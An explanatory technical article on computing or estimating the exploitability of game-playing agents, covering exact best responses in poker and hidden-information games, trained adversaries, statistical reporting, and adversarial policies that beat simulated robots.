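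Even a known attack can be hard to evaluate exactly. Littman and colleagues prove that evaluating a fixed sequence of actions in a compactly described game is PP-complete, which makes it about as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. Simulating the attack is easy, however, because a program can draw the new value of each variable in turn. A tester can therefore estimate how often a known attack succeeds in a game with $2^{60}$ states, even though computing the worst case is infeasible.

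These results describe the hardest games. Many other games have structure that makes an exact check much faster, and researchers have studied such structure most thoroughly in games with hidden information.

### An exact best response, step by step

In such games, a best-response program can use the sequence form, which describes a policy by the sequences of actions a player might take. Each sequence's weight is the product of the player's own probabilities for the actions in it. The weight doesn't include the probabilities of chance events or the other player's actions.

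In a small example card game, each player starts by putting one chip in the pot. The adversary always holds a queen, and the agent gets a king or a jack with equal probability. The agent can bet a chip or quit. If it bets, the adversary can fold or call by matching the bet. After a call, the agent can bet another chip or quit, and the adversary can fold or call the second bet. If the adversary calls twice, the higher card wins.

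Suppose the frozen agent always bets with a king. With a jack, it makes the first bet 80% of the time and, if called, the second bet 75% of the time. With a king, the sequences of betting once and betting twice both have weight 1. With a jack, quitting at once has weight 0.2, betting once has weight 0.8, betting and then quitting has weight 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, and betting twice has weight 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6.

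Let $x$ be the vector of the agent's weights and $y$ the vector of the adversary's. The payoff matrix $A$ has a row for each of the agent's sequences and a column for each of the adversary's. Where a pair of sequences ends the game, the entry is the agent's payoff multiplied by the probability of the chance events, and elsewhere it is zero. The agent's expected payoff is then

$$u(\pi,\sigma) = x^{\mathsf T} A\, y$$

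Since $x$ is fixed, the program can compute $g = A^{\mathsf T} x$ once. This vector gives the contribution of each adversary sequence to the agent's payoff:

| Adversary's sequence | Calculation | Contribution to the agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No action yet (agent quits) | 0.5 × 0.2 × (−1) | −0.1 |
| Fold | 0.5 × 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 | 0.9 |
| Call (agent then quits) | 0.5 × 0.2 × (−2) | −0.2 |
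| Call, then fold | 0.5 × 1 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 2 | 1.6 |
| Call, then call | 0.5 × 1 × 3 + 0.5 × 0.6 × (−3) | 0.6 |

The program then chooses the adversary's actions, starting with its last decision. Calling the second bet leaves the agent with 0.6 and folding leaves it with 1.6, so the adversary should call. Calling the first bet is therefore worth −0.2 + 0.6 = 0.4 to the agent, compared with 0.9 for folding, so the adversary should call that bet too. The agent's worst-case value is −0.1 + 0.4 = 0.3 chips per game. The order matters because calling the first bet is a good choice only if the adversary also calls the second. If it folded to the second bet, calling the first would be worth 1.4 to the agent, and the adversary would do better to fold immediately.

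In a large game, each of these steps takes a lot of computation. The program must first query the agent's network at every information state, which Rudolph and colleagues do for games with up to 27 million of them. Their payoff matrices are too big to store, so the program generates entries from the rules of the game as it needs them. In their board games, it splits the work among processors by the first two moves, which have 9 × 9 = 81 possibilities. Computing $g$ takes 30 to 90 seconds, depending on the game and the machine. Choosing the actions at the end takes time proportional to the number of information states.

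The memory savings come from the sequence form, which is roughly 1,000 times more compact than the game tree. The table gives the time for one best response on a machine with 24 cores and 256 GB of memory:

| Game | States | Information states | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice, two five-sided dice each | 236 million | 15.7 million | 11 seconds |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 19.9 billion | 6.0 million | 27 seconds |
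| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 27.1 billion | 23.3 million | 27 seconds |
| Dark Hex, 3×3 | 19.1 billion | 6.1 million | 47 seconds |
| Abrupt Dark Hex, 3×3 | 29.3 billion | 27.3 million | 47 seconds |

In the phantom and dark games, players don't see each other's moves. A player who tries to take an occupied cell has to choose another one or, in the abrupt versions, loses the turn. OpenSpiel ran out of memory on all five games. On a smaller version of Liar's Dice that OpenSpiel could handle, it took 527 seconds, while the new program took 0.45 seconds. The earlier papers that Rudolph and colleagues list reported exact exploitability only for games with at most 24,576 information states.

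They also found a simpler proof that one first-player policy for 3×3 Dark Hex, which never randomises, beats every opponent. They computed that it wins with probability exactly 1 against an opponent that chooses uniformly at random. Such an opponent plays every possible line with some positive probability, so a single losing line would have brought the figure below 1. The calculation must be exact, because a long run of simulated wins could miss a very unlikely losing line.

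### Limit hold'em

The largest game in which researchers have computed exact best responses is heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker that people play competitively. Two players each get two private cards, share five public ones and bet fixed amounts. *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games* (2013) counts 3.16 × 10¹⁷ states and 3.19 × 10¹⁴ information states in the game, about 10 million times as many of each as in the largest games above.

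Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, used a higher count of 9.17 × 10¹⁷ states. They estimated that visiting them all at three billion states per second would take ten years. With four improvements that keep the answer exact, they cut this to 76 days on a single processor, or just over a day on 72.

The most important speedup relies on all the betting being public. The agent can't see the adversary's cards, so its betting probabilities are the same whatever the adversary holds. The program can therefore go through each public sequence of bets and cards once and evaluate all of the adversary's possible hands together. There are up to 1,326 of these hands, so this avoids up to 1,325 repeated queries of the agent's policy. Johanson and colleagues estimate that this made the calculation about 110 times faster.

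Another improvement speeds up the comparison of hands at the end of a game. Comparing every adversary hand with every agent hand takes a number of steps proportional to the square of the number of hands. If the program sorts the hands by strength first, it can go through them in order and keep running totals of the probability that the agent holds something weaker, equal or stronger. The two players can't hold the same card, so the program subtracts from these totals the probabilities of agent hands that contain either of the adversary's cards. The hand with both cards is then subtracted twice, so the program adds its probability back once. This method gives the same result 7.7 times faster.

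Two hands that differ only in their suits are often equivalent, and treating them as one reduces the calculation further by making the tree of public events 21.5 times smaller. This is valid only if the agent plays equivalent hands identically. Checking a neural network that has learned to treat hearts slightly differently from spades would require the full calculation, or a wrapper that converts equivalent hands to a single form before passing them to the network.

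Finally, the program divides the game at the point where the first three public cards appear. This gives 24,570 separate parts, which take about 4.5 minutes each and can be computed in parallel.

The agent's speed can still be an obstacle. Limit hold'em has 1.38 × 10¹³ information states even after merging equivalent hands (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017, *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*). At a million queries per second, querying a network in every state would take about 160 days. The programs that Johanson and colleagues tested mostly stored their policies in tables, which are fast to read. Bowling and colleagues could not compute the exploitability of one older program, PsOpti4, because it took too long to choose its actions.

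### A nearly perfect poker player

Bowling and colleagues published their solution of limit hold'em in 2015. Their program, Cepheus, improved its policy by playing against itself for 1,579 rounds, each covering the entire game. This took 68.5 days on 200 computers with 24 cores each, or 900 core-years. An exact best-response calculation showed that Cepheus loses at most 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per game, averaged over the two seats. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a game. Finding the policy took thousands of times as much computing as a single check of the kind Johanson and colleagues performed.

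The researchers call the game "essentially" solved, because no human could play long enough to notice the remaining weakness. Someone who plays 200 games an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years completes about 61 million games. The result of one game has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so with 95% confidence the average over a lifetime could detect only a loss larger than

$$1.64 \times \frac{5}{\sqrt{200 \times 12 \times 365 \times 70}} \approx 0.00105 \text{ big blinds per game}$$

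An opponent who played a best response for a lifetime would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of finishing behind, so match results could not reliably reveal the weakness that the exact calculation measures.

The worst-case values of Cepheus in each seat also bound the game value. The dealer can guarantee Cepheus's worst-case value as dealer, so the game value for the dealer is at least that high. Cepheus's worst-case value in the other seat limits how much any dealer can win against it, which gives an upper bound. The dealer's advantage is therefore between 87.7 and 89.7 thousandths of a big blind per game, which proves that the dealer has the better seat.

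### Weaknesses that matches did not reveal

Before 2011, developers of poker programs had to judge their progress by competitions. Johanson and colleagues computed the exploitability of seven programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition and found values between 135 and 422 thousandths of a big blind per game. A program that folds every hand loses 750, and a strong professional aims to win at least 50. Rockhopper, the highest-ranked of the seven in the competition, had an exploitability of 300. The least exploitable program, a version of Hyperborean, had an exploitability of 135 but lost very slightly to Rockhopper when the two played each other.

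Later matches against Cepheus also gave little idea of the true differences. The table shows the losses that Bowling and colleagues report for several older programs, in thousandths of a big blind per game:

| Program | Year | Loss to a best response | Loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris | 2008 | 235.3 | 22.2 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean | 2009 | 440.8 | 18.9 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean | 2010 | 135.4 | 10.8 ± 2.5 |
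| Hyperborean | 2011 | 106.0 | 8.0 ± 2.4 |
| CFR-BR | 2012 | 37.1 | 9.2 ± 2.6 |

The 2009 version of Hyperborean did better against Cepheus than Polaris did, but a best response could win almost twice as much from Hyperborean as from Polaris. Hyperborean's developers solved a simplified game in separate fragments, which allowed more detail but gave no guarantee about the whole policy.

Exact checks also showed that more training can make an agent more exploitable. Most developers solved a simplified version of poker that treats similar hands as identical. As training went on, the policy's exploitability in the simplified game kept falling. In real poker it fell quickly at first and then slowly rose again, a rise developers would have missed without the exact calculation. Johanson and colleagues compare this to overfitting, where a model keeps improving on its training data while getting worse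 on new data.

A real opponent might not be able to win this much. Johanson and colleagues think it unlikely that an adversary could win 135 thousandths of a big blind per game from the best program of 2010 without knowing its complete policy in advance. A certificate still has to allow for an adversary that knows the policy.

Rudolph and colleagues used their faster program to compare seven training methods across 7,000 training runs, which took more than 345,000 processor-hours. For each game and method, they ran 50 combinations of settings three times each, then ran the best five ten more times each. Four methods came from research on games. The other three were general-purpose policy-gradient methods, which directly adjust a network to make actions that earned higher rewards more likely.

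One of the game-based methods, PSRO, follows double oracle but trains its best responses by reinforcement learning instead of computing them exactly. Rudolph and colleagues use a scale on which an exploitability of 1 means a best response wins every game from either seat. PSRO's median exploitability was between 0.989 and 1 in the four board games. When they allowed more training for each best response, the median was 1 in all four. A few runs did find perfect play in Dark Hex. ESCHER, a method based on counterfactual regret minimisation, was uncompetitive in every game. The other two game-based methods, NFSP and R-NaD, sometimes came close to the policy-gradient methods but usually did worse.

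The proof that double oracle converges assumes exact best responses and enough rounds. PSRO's best responses are approximate, and within a budget of 10 million game steps, spending more steps on each response leaves fewer for additional rounds. A proof about the training method therefore can't replace checking the trained agent.

The general-purpose methods did best when developers chose the right settings. These methods can add a reward for randomising, called an entropy bonus, which makes an agent harder to predict. They worked best when this bonus had a weight between 0.05 and 0.2, but the defaults in seven popular software libraries were between 0 and 0.01. A developer who kept the default could easily have concluded that the method doesn't work in such games.

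These rankings may not hold in other settings. Four of the five games are quite similar, the study tested only one version of each game-based method, and exploitability was still falling when training stopped. However, each agent's exploitability figure is exact, whatever the ranking.

In Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, a solver that keeps a table of every information state reached an exploitability of 0.0004 after 512 rounds, while one of the best policy-gradient methods reached about 0.14 in a separate test. Each round of the solver uses the same vector $g$ that a best-response calculation needs, so when an exact check is fast enough to repeat hundreds of times, a developer can often solve the game outright.

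### Exact checks in 2026

Researchers now use these games to test new training methods. Standard methods judge an action partly by what happened afterwards, which adds noise because it depends on the actions the players happened to sample next. Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, instead average over the actions the players might have sampled. In Liar's Dice and the two abrupt games, their method lowered exact exploitability by more than 15% compared with tuned versions of four other methods.

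Holeček and Lisý tested whether agents can learn from fewer real games by practising in a learned model of the game. Across five games, this lowered NashConv with less real play early in training. They don't expect it to replace well-tuned ordinary methods where simulation takes little compute.

Exploitability can also be computed exactly in games with enormous state spaces if the games are designed for it. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (Lanier, Monette and colleagues, 2026) starts with a small game such as Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards, and replaces each decision with a task in which the player walks across a grid to select an action. The agent needs long sequences of coordinated moves, but its walk affects the opponent's winnings only through the action it selects. If the agent's walk ends in a bet 70% of the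 time and a pass 30%, the tester can replace the walk with those two probabilities and compute a best response in the small game.

Exact checking allowed Lanier and colleagues to detect a subtle fault in their training method. To save time, they started some practice games from the middle of recorded ones. In games with hidden information, this can give an agent wrong beliefs about what its opponent holds, and so change the policy it learns. They reduced the problem by giving the agent a signal indicating which kind of start it is playing from. The check depends on how the games were built, so it doesn't carry over to a video game in which movement and strategy affect each other throughout.

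### Games beyond exact traversal

In limit hold'em, the possible bets in each round don't depend on earlier rounds, so *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games* can count the decision points with a single formula. In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any amount up to all of their chips, so their options depend on what they have bet before. The version researchers commonly use has roughly 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, compared with about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions in Go. Visiting each decision point once, at three billion per second, would take about 10¹⁴³ years. Improvements like those of Johanson and colleagues, which together cut the computation by a factor of many thousands, make no practical difference at this scale.

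Fixing the agent makes exact checking only a little easier. A Go program that never randomises has only one move to check on each of its turns, but the adversary may still have hundreds of options on each of its own. With 200 options on each of 50 turns, the adversary has about 10¹¹⁵ sequences of moves.

Researchers therefore evaluate agents for these games through matches. Fan and Farina report exact exploitability for their smaller games, but only match results for no-limit hold'em and Dou Dizhu, a three-player card game with at least 10⁵³ information states. In no-limit hold'em, their agent beat the program Slumbot by 33 ± 19 thousandths of a big blind per hand over a million hands.

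*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) made such matches more informative by using a very strong opponent and a statistical correction for luck that reduces the number of hands needed by a factor of ten. In March 2026, the best language model tested, GPT-5.3, lost 160 ± 30 thousandths of a big blind per hand. The opponent plays close to an equilibrium and does not adapt, so it gains from actions that are bad in themselves but not from a habit of taking reasonable actions too often. The language models rarely randomised, and one reraised only with its very best hands, so an opponent could infer its likely hand from a reraise. Provost and colleagues expect that an adversary that looked for such patterns could win considerably more, but the benchmark does not measure how much.

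## How is a best response learned when the game is too large to search?

When an exact calculation would take too long, a tester can train an adversary by reinforcement learning. The adversary takes an action, the simulator samples the frozen agent's reply and any chance events, and the adversary sees the outcome. Since the frozen agent is part of the environment, any method for training a single player can train the adversary. Training usually doesn't reach a true best response, so the adversary's average winnings are only a lower bound on what a best response would win.

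The methods differ mainly in how much they use the tester's access to the agent. Some use the agent's action probabilities to infer its likely hidden information. Others only play against it and learn from the results.

### Local best response in poker

Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, introduced local best response, a program that needs no training. It plays ordinary hands of no-limit hold'em against the frozen agent and chooses each action with a short calculation.

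The program first works out how likely the agent is to hold each pair of cards. At the start of a hand, all pairs that don't include any of the program's own cards are equally likely. Whenever the agent acts, the program uses the frozen policy to calculate how probable that action would have been with each possible pair, then updates the pairs' probabilities by Bayes' rule. These probabilities are exact because the tester has the agent's policy.

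Suppose all the public cards are out and the agent is equally likely to hold a better or worse hand than the adversary. The agent always bets with the better hand and bets half the time with the worse one. If it bets, the weights become 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for the better hand and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the worse one, so the agent has the better hand with probability 0.5 / 0.75 = 2/3.

The program then estimates the value of each available action, counting a fold as 0. Let $M$ be the number of chips in the pot, $c$ the cost of calling and $p$ the probability of winning if both players show their cards. The value of a call is

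$$U(\text{call}) = pM - (1-p)\,c$$

For a raise of $a$ more chips, the program also computes the probability $f$ that the agent folds, and the probability $p'$ of winning against the hands the agent would not fold:

$$U(\text{raise } a) = fM + (1-f)\,\big[\,p'(M+a) - (1-p')(c+a)\,\big]$$

Suppose the program has a one-in-three chance of holding the better hand, the pot holds 4 chips, and a call costs 1. Calling is then worth 4/3 − 2/3 ≈ 0.67 chips. If the agent would answer a raise of 2 by folding every hand worse than the program's and no better ones, raising wins the pot a third of the time and loses 3 chips otherwise. That is an average loss of 0.67 chips, so the program calls. If the agent would also fold half of its better hands, it would fold two thirds of the time. Raising would then be worth 1.67 chips, so the program would raise.

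Before the last public card appears, $p$ is an average over all the cards that could still come. The formulas also assume that nobody bets again after the current action. This assumption keeps the search one action deep, but it is also the method's main weakness.

Local best response's weakness is easy to measure against an agent that always calls. In the competition format, each player has 200 big blinds. A best response waits until all the cards are out, then bets everything if it is more likely than not to win. It does so on half of the hands and wins three quarters of those bets, so it earns 200 × ½ × (¾ − ¼) = 50 big blinds per hand. Local best response earned only 34, because it bets everything as soon as its chance of winning exceeds 50%, even though later cards may weaken its hand. When Lisý and Bowling made it call in the first two of the four betting rounds, it earned 49.

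### More bet sizes, smaller winnings

Having more options can lower the winnings of local best response, but never those of a true best response, which can ignore the extra options. The table gives local best response's winnings against four programs built for the Annual Computer Poker Competition, in thousandths of a big blind per hand, with 95% confidence intervals. When it could bet only in the last two rounds, it checked or called in the first two.

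| Options open to the adversary | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call, all rounds | 1,048 ± 68 | 721 ± 56 | 522 ± 50 | 407 ± 47 |
| 56 bet sizes as well, all rounds | 619 ± 117 | 574 ± 125 | 763 ± 84 | 2,429 ± 134 |
| Pot-sized and all-in bets, last two rounds | 4,040 ± 147 | 3,852 ± 141 | 4,020 ± 115 | 2,597 ± 140 |
| 56 bet sizes, last two rounds | 5,062 ± 152 | 4,675 ± 152 | 3,763 ± 104 | 3,302 ± 122 |

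Against both versions of Hyperborean, the adversary won less with 56 bet sizes than when it couldn't bet at all. Taking away its bets in the first two rounds then raised its winnings about eightfold.

Lisý and Bowling attribute this to the method being greedy. It values a call without counting what it could win by betting later, when more information about the cards is available. It therefore rates a large early bet above waiting, and such a bet may also make the agent fold before putting much money into the pot. With more bet sizes to choose from, the method finds such a bet more often.

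Every figure in the table is still a valid lower bound, up to sampling error, so the highest one for each program is the most informative. Based on these figures, we can say with 97.5% confidence that each of the four programs loses more than 3,180 to a best response, whereas a player who folds every hand loses 750. Matches among the top three programs of 2016 had all ended with margins below 24, and Act1, the least exploitable of the four in these tests, had lost to Slumbot.

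The method can be uninformative, as it was for a fifth program. It distinguishes every possible hand, but it computed its policy for a game with only four actions: fold, call, bet the size of the pot, or bet everything. An exact best response limited to those actions won 90 from it, while local best response with the same actions lost 536. A tester who had only the second result would have learned nothing, because an adversary can always at least break even.

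With 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds, local best response won 2,403 from the same program. The program's strategy covered only some bet sizes, so it had to treat every other bet as one of those, and the adversary profited from the errors. The exact figure of 90 was correct for adversaries limited to four actions, but the real game has no such limit.

*Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (Milec, Kubíček and Lisý, 2021) replaces the assumption that betting stops. Its adversary computes a best response for the next few actions and assumes that both players play perfectly after that. A neural network can estimate the value of perfect play in advance, and the same network works against any agent. If these estimates are exact, the adversary never earns less than the game value. Local best response has no such guarantee, and in Leduc poker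 it could no longer win anything from a policy trained for 34 rounds.

This adversary usually won more when it searched further ahead, but sometimes it won less. It may exploit a small early mistake by the agent and so steer the game away from a part where the agent makes a much bigger one.

### Tree search guided by a learned network

Timbers and colleagues wanted a method that needs no poker knowledge. They kept the exact tracking of hidden information, but replaced the fixed assumption about the rest of the game with a neural network that learns what a position is worth against this particular agent. The search is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many continuations and spends most of its effort on the promising ones. For each of the adversary's decisions, it works as follows:

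1. The program computes the probability of every hidden state from the agent's policy, as local best response does, and draws one of them.
2. It simulates play from there. On the agent's turns, it takes actions from the frozen policy. On the adversary's turns, it prefers actions that have done well so far or that the network recommends, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried.
3. When the simulation reaches a new position, the program adds it to the search tree and uses the network's estimate of the final payoff. If the game has ended, it uses the actual payoff.
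4. It updates the averages along the path and starts again with a newly drawn hidden state.
5. After a fixed number of simulations, it chooses an action according to how often it tried each one.

The search tree has one node for each of the adversary's information states, regardless of which hidden state the program sampled. Otherwise the adversary could choose different actions against strong and weak hands, as if it could see the agent's cards.

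The search also has to draw hidden states with the right probabilities. In the example above, a program that treated the agent's two hands as equally likely after a bet would value a call at 1.5 chips instead of 0.67. Earlier versions of this search drew from the wrong distribution, and they don't converge to a best response however long they run.

The program then uses the games it has played to train the network. Let $v$ be the network's estimate of the payoff, $z$ the payoff that the adversary eventually received, $\rho(b)$ the network's recommended probability for action $b$, and $q(b)$ the share of simulations in which the search tried that action. Training reduces

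$$(z-v)^2 \;-\; \sum_b q(b)\,\log \rho(b)$$

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term improves the estimates, and the second moves the recommendations towards what the search preferred. A better network makes the next searches stronger, and they provide better training data in turn.

The method needs a lot of hardware. Each experiment used about 128 specialised chips to play games and four more to train the network. The method also needs a list of hidden states short enough to keep in memory. Hold'em has at most 1,326 pairs of cards to track, but other games can have far more hidden states.

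Simulations query the agent's policy constantly, so a slow agent makes the search slow. Timbers and colleagues suggest training a fast imitation of the agent and using it inside the search. If the tester can see only the agent's actions, they can estimate its action probabilities by querying it repeatedly. Errors in the imitation weaken the adversary, but the adversary's score is still a valid lower bound if it is measured in games against the real agent.

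### How close the learned adversary comes

In games where the exact answer is known, testers can measure how much a learned adversary misses. Timbers and colleagues did this in limit hold'em with three very simple agents. The table gives NashConv in thousandths of a big blind per game, summed over both seats, so an agent that always folds has a NashConv of 2 × 750 = 1,500.

| Agent | Learned adversary | Local best response | Exact NashConv |
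|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Always calls | 2,270 (97%) | 2,310 (99%) | 2,330 |
| Acts at random | 7,960 (90%) | 5,690 (65%) | 8,800 |

Local best response does slightly better against the agent that always calls, because its assumption about the rest of the hand is true of that agent. The assumption is wrong against random play, and the method misses a third of the possible winnings there.

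These figures come from the version published in 2022. In the 2020 version, Timbers and colleagues reported that the learned adversary recovered 69% against the agent that always calls and 99% against the random agent. The first figure later rose by 28 points and the second fell by 9, so a tester shouldn't treat the share recovered in one set of experiments as a fixed property of the method.

The 2020 version also tested policies that neural networks had learned. In Leduc poker and Liar's Dice, the adversary recovered between 86% and 97% of their exact NashConv. In Leduc poker, learning the response took 150 seconds, about five million times as long as the exact calculation, which took 30 microseconds. When an exact calculation is possible, training an adversary makes sense only as a test of the training method.

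In the later version, the adversary also faced policies trained for only ten rounds of CFR+, which are better than random but still exploitable. It recovered between 94.9% and 99.9% of what an exact best response wins in three sizes of Goofspiel, a card game of simultaneous bids, and on four small maps of the pursuit game Scotland Yard. With more rounds of CFR+, the learned and exact figures stayed close in absolute terms, but the percentages became erratic because even a small error is a large fraction of a low exploitability. For example, an error of 0.005 is half of a true exploitability of 0.01.

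The agents in these tests were weak or the games were small, because the comparison required an exact figure. A share of 97% against an agent that always calls doesn't imply a similar share against a strong agent in a huge game, whose remaining mistakes may be rare and hard to find.

Learned adversaries also give some idea of how hard a weakness is to find. In Leduc poker, a policy from seven rounds of CFR+ has nearly the same exploitability as an agent that always folds (1.01 and 1), but the adversary needed much more training to exploit the CFR+ policy. That difficulty doesn't change the worst case, but it may matter to an operator who expects attackers with limited time.

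### Three adversaries against Slumbot

No exact exploitability figure exists for no-limit hold'em, so researchers can only compare lower bounds. Timbers and colleagues trained their adversary against a reconstruction of Slumbot 2016, using only four actions: fold, call, pot-sized bet and all-in. It won 1,259 thousandths of a big blind per hand. They compared this with older results for local best response, which won 763 when it could use 56 bet sizes in all rounds, but more than 3,700 when it could use them only in the last two.

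But the two groups had tested different versions of Slumbot. Milec and colleagues confirmed this with the program's developer and reran local best response on the version that Timbers and colleagues had used. It won 1,388 ± 150, and making it wait until the last two rounds no longer helped. Milec and colleagues' own adversary won 1,774 ± 137 with the same four actions.

The learned adversary had therefore found no more than about 71% of the weakness, or 77% if the true figure for the stronger adversary is at the bottom of its confidence interval. No one could have detected this shortfall from the original result. The figure of 1,774 is also only a lower bound, for adversaries limited to four actions.

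### Adversaries trained by standard methods

Many researchers train an adversary with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, usually DQN or PPO, without using tree search or the agent's probabilities. The network takes the adversary's information state as input, so it has to learn what the agent's actions reveal.

A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the total future payoff $Q(x,b)$ of taking action $b$ in information state $x$. After each step, training moves the estimate towards

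$$r + \gamma \max_{b'} Q(x',b')$$

where $r$ is the payoff just received and $x'$ is the next information state. During training, the adversary sometimes acts at random to discover new options. In the evaluation, it always takes the action with the highest estimate.

*Beyond Reasoning* (Dewey, Botyánszki et al., 2025) used DQN adversaries to test Solly, an agent for a reduced form of Liar's Poker. Each player gets three digits from 1 to 3. Players take turns either bidding on how often a digit appears in all hands combined or challenging the last bid. The final bidder wins one unit from each opponent if the bid is correct and otherwise pays each of them one unit.

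The three-player version has about 10¹⁷ states. Dewey and colleagues trained a separate adversary for each seat against two frozen copies of Solly. Each adversary had a small network with three layers of 64 units and trained for a million steps. After every 5,000 steps, it played 1,000 evaluation rounds without exploration. They reported the average score over the last ten evaluations.

The adversaries won about 1 unit per round, out of a possible 2, against a copy of Solly saved early in its training, and about 0.25 against later copies. Results were similar in all three seats, so no position was an obvious weak point.

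A falling score can mean that the agent has improved or that the adversary can no longer find its weaknesses. To test the second explanation, Dewey and colleagues made the layers of the adversary's network four times as large, and it won no more than before. Network size is therefore an unlikely cause, but a larger DQN uses the same training algorithm and may miss the same exploits. For this reason, Dewey and colleagues call their figure a lower bound.

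In the two-player version, an adversary won 56% of 1,000 hands against Solly. Five expert human players won 52% of 100 hands against it, too few hands to distinguish that result from chance.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. It makes an action more likely when that action led to a better result than expected, and limits how far the policy can move in one update. In the doctoral thesis *Reinforcement Learning*, Ding (2026) trained PPO adversaries against agents for a two-player fighting game until the adversaries' results levelled off. By then, the adversaries beat every agent more than half of the time. The agent trained only in the single-player version of the game had a measured exploitability of 0.99.

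Training can also fail by chance. Two adversaries with the same settings but different random seeds start with different networks and try different actions, so one may find an exploit that the other misses. Holeček and Lisý therefore trained ten PPO adversaries against each agent in two games too large for an exact check, Goofspiel with 13 cards and Battleship on a 5×5 board. They reported the strongest adversary's result and computed the average over all ten. The ranking of training methods was the same by either measure in Goofspiel. In Battleship, only one pair of methods, adjacent in the ranking, swapped places at each stage of training.

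Holeček and Lisý also checked each adversary against a minimum. Self-play training usually produces a policy for the adversary's seat as well, and a best response must win at least as much from the agent as that policy does. In Goofspiel, the average over the ten adversaries fell below this minimum in two of the ten training runs for one method at the last stage of training. Holeček and Lisý marked the result as a sign that the training budget was too small. A tester who gets such a result already has a better adversary in the self-play policy.

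Different algorithms can fail in different ways, so varying the algorithm may help more than varying the seed. In *Mean-Field Diffuser*, Li, Wang and Jin (2026) study games with hundreds or thousands of agents. They trained one adversary with PPO and another with REINFORCE, a simpler method of the same family. A third always took the action with the highest estimated payoff. They reported the highest of the three results, averaged over 1,000 games, as a lower bound on the true exploitability.

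Viano, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation*, trained agents to play Connect Four by imitating a perfect player, then tested them against an approximate best response and weaker opponents of known quality. Their better agent won 97% of its games against a program that often made random mistakes, 32% against one that rarely did, and 21% against the approximate best response. The first player can force a win in Connect Four, so the last result shows that the agent falls at least 79 percentage points short of perfect play from that seat, apart from sampling error.

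### Scoring the chosen adversary on fresh games

Reporting only the strongest of several adversaries can make an agent look more exploitable than it is. Suppose a tester trains ten adversaries that would each win exactly half of their games in the long run, and each plays 100 games. Their win rates will vary by about 5 percentage points through luck alone, and the highest of the ten will be about 58% on average. A tester who reports that figure is reporting a weakness that doesn't exist.

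The remedy is to choose the adversary first and then test it in new games. In 1,000 new games, the chosen adversary would win about 50%, give or take 3 points, and the apparent weakness would disappear. The same problem arises when a tester saves many versions of one adversary during training and picks the highest-scoring one. Averaging the last ten evaluations, as Dewey and colleagues did, avoids picking a version that scored high by luck.

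Fresh games should also use new random events. If the simulator repeats the same 1,000 hands during training, an adversary can memorise the cards and win in a way that wouldn't work in a real game.

With $n$ fresh games, an average result of $\bar{x}$ and a standard deviation of $\hat{s}$, the tester can claim with about 95% confidence that the adversary wins at least

$$\bar{x} - 1.64\,\frac{\hat{s}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

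per game in the long run. In the two-player version of Liar's Poker, the adversary won an average of 0.12 units per hand from Solly, with a standard error of 0.03. If those hands played no part in choosing the adversary, it wins at least 0.12 − 1.64 × 0.03 ≈ 0.07 per hand.

If playing more games is impractical, the tester can apply a stricter standard to the original ones. With ten adversaries, each claim needs a confidence level of 99.5% instead of 95% to keep the chance of any false claim below 5%. In the example with 100 games each, an adversary would then have to win about 63 before the tester could claim a weakness. The tester needs no statistics if the game involves no chance and the agent never randomises, because an adversary that has won once can repeat the same moves to win again.

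A result reported without a confidence interval is hard to compare with later ones. Timbers and colleagues gave no interval for their result against Slumbot, so Milec and colleagues could say only that their own adversary was significantly better if the earlier test had covered more than 50,000 hands.

Evaluating a poker agent takes many hands because luck has a large effect on each result. Lisý and Bowling played each of 50,000 deals twice, with the players swapping seats and cards, so that good cards helped both sides equally. They also averaged each hand's result over all the cards the agent could have held, given its actions. Together these techniques narrowed the confidence intervals by about 20%, which would otherwise have taken over 50% more hands.

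The evaluation must also hide the agent's random choices from the adversary. Some poker programs randomise in a way that makes their exact probabilities hard to obtain, so the adversary estimates them by querying the program many times. If the program then plays an action sampled in those queries, the adversary knows something about the choice in advance and may win more than a best response could. Lisý and Bowling therefore drew a new, independent sample for the action the agent played.

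## What happened when strong agents met trained adversaries?

Trained adversaries have beaten agents that rarely lost to ordinary opponents. One of these agents was a Go program far stronger than any human. Most of the adversaries needed only a small fraction of the training that the agents had received, and some of them lose to amateurs.

### Simulated robots

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues trained adversaries against simulated robots that compete in penalty kicks, sumo wrestling and a blocking game. Another team had already trained the robots for at least 680 million steps against older versions of their opponents. Each adversary trained with PPO for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many, with no access to the robot's network and a reward only at the end of each game.

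In the blocking game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The runner's policy is fixed and stores nothing between steps, so an adversary trained to block it faces an ordinary MDP with infinitely many states. An ordinary blocker won 47% of its games against this runner. The adversary won 86% without ever standing up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner, which observes its opponent's joints, moved badly in response.

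To confirm this explanation, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's view of its opponent with a fixed, typical starting position. The blinded runner won 99% of its games against the adversary. Against the ordinary blocker, blinding raised the runner's loss rate from 47% to 78%.

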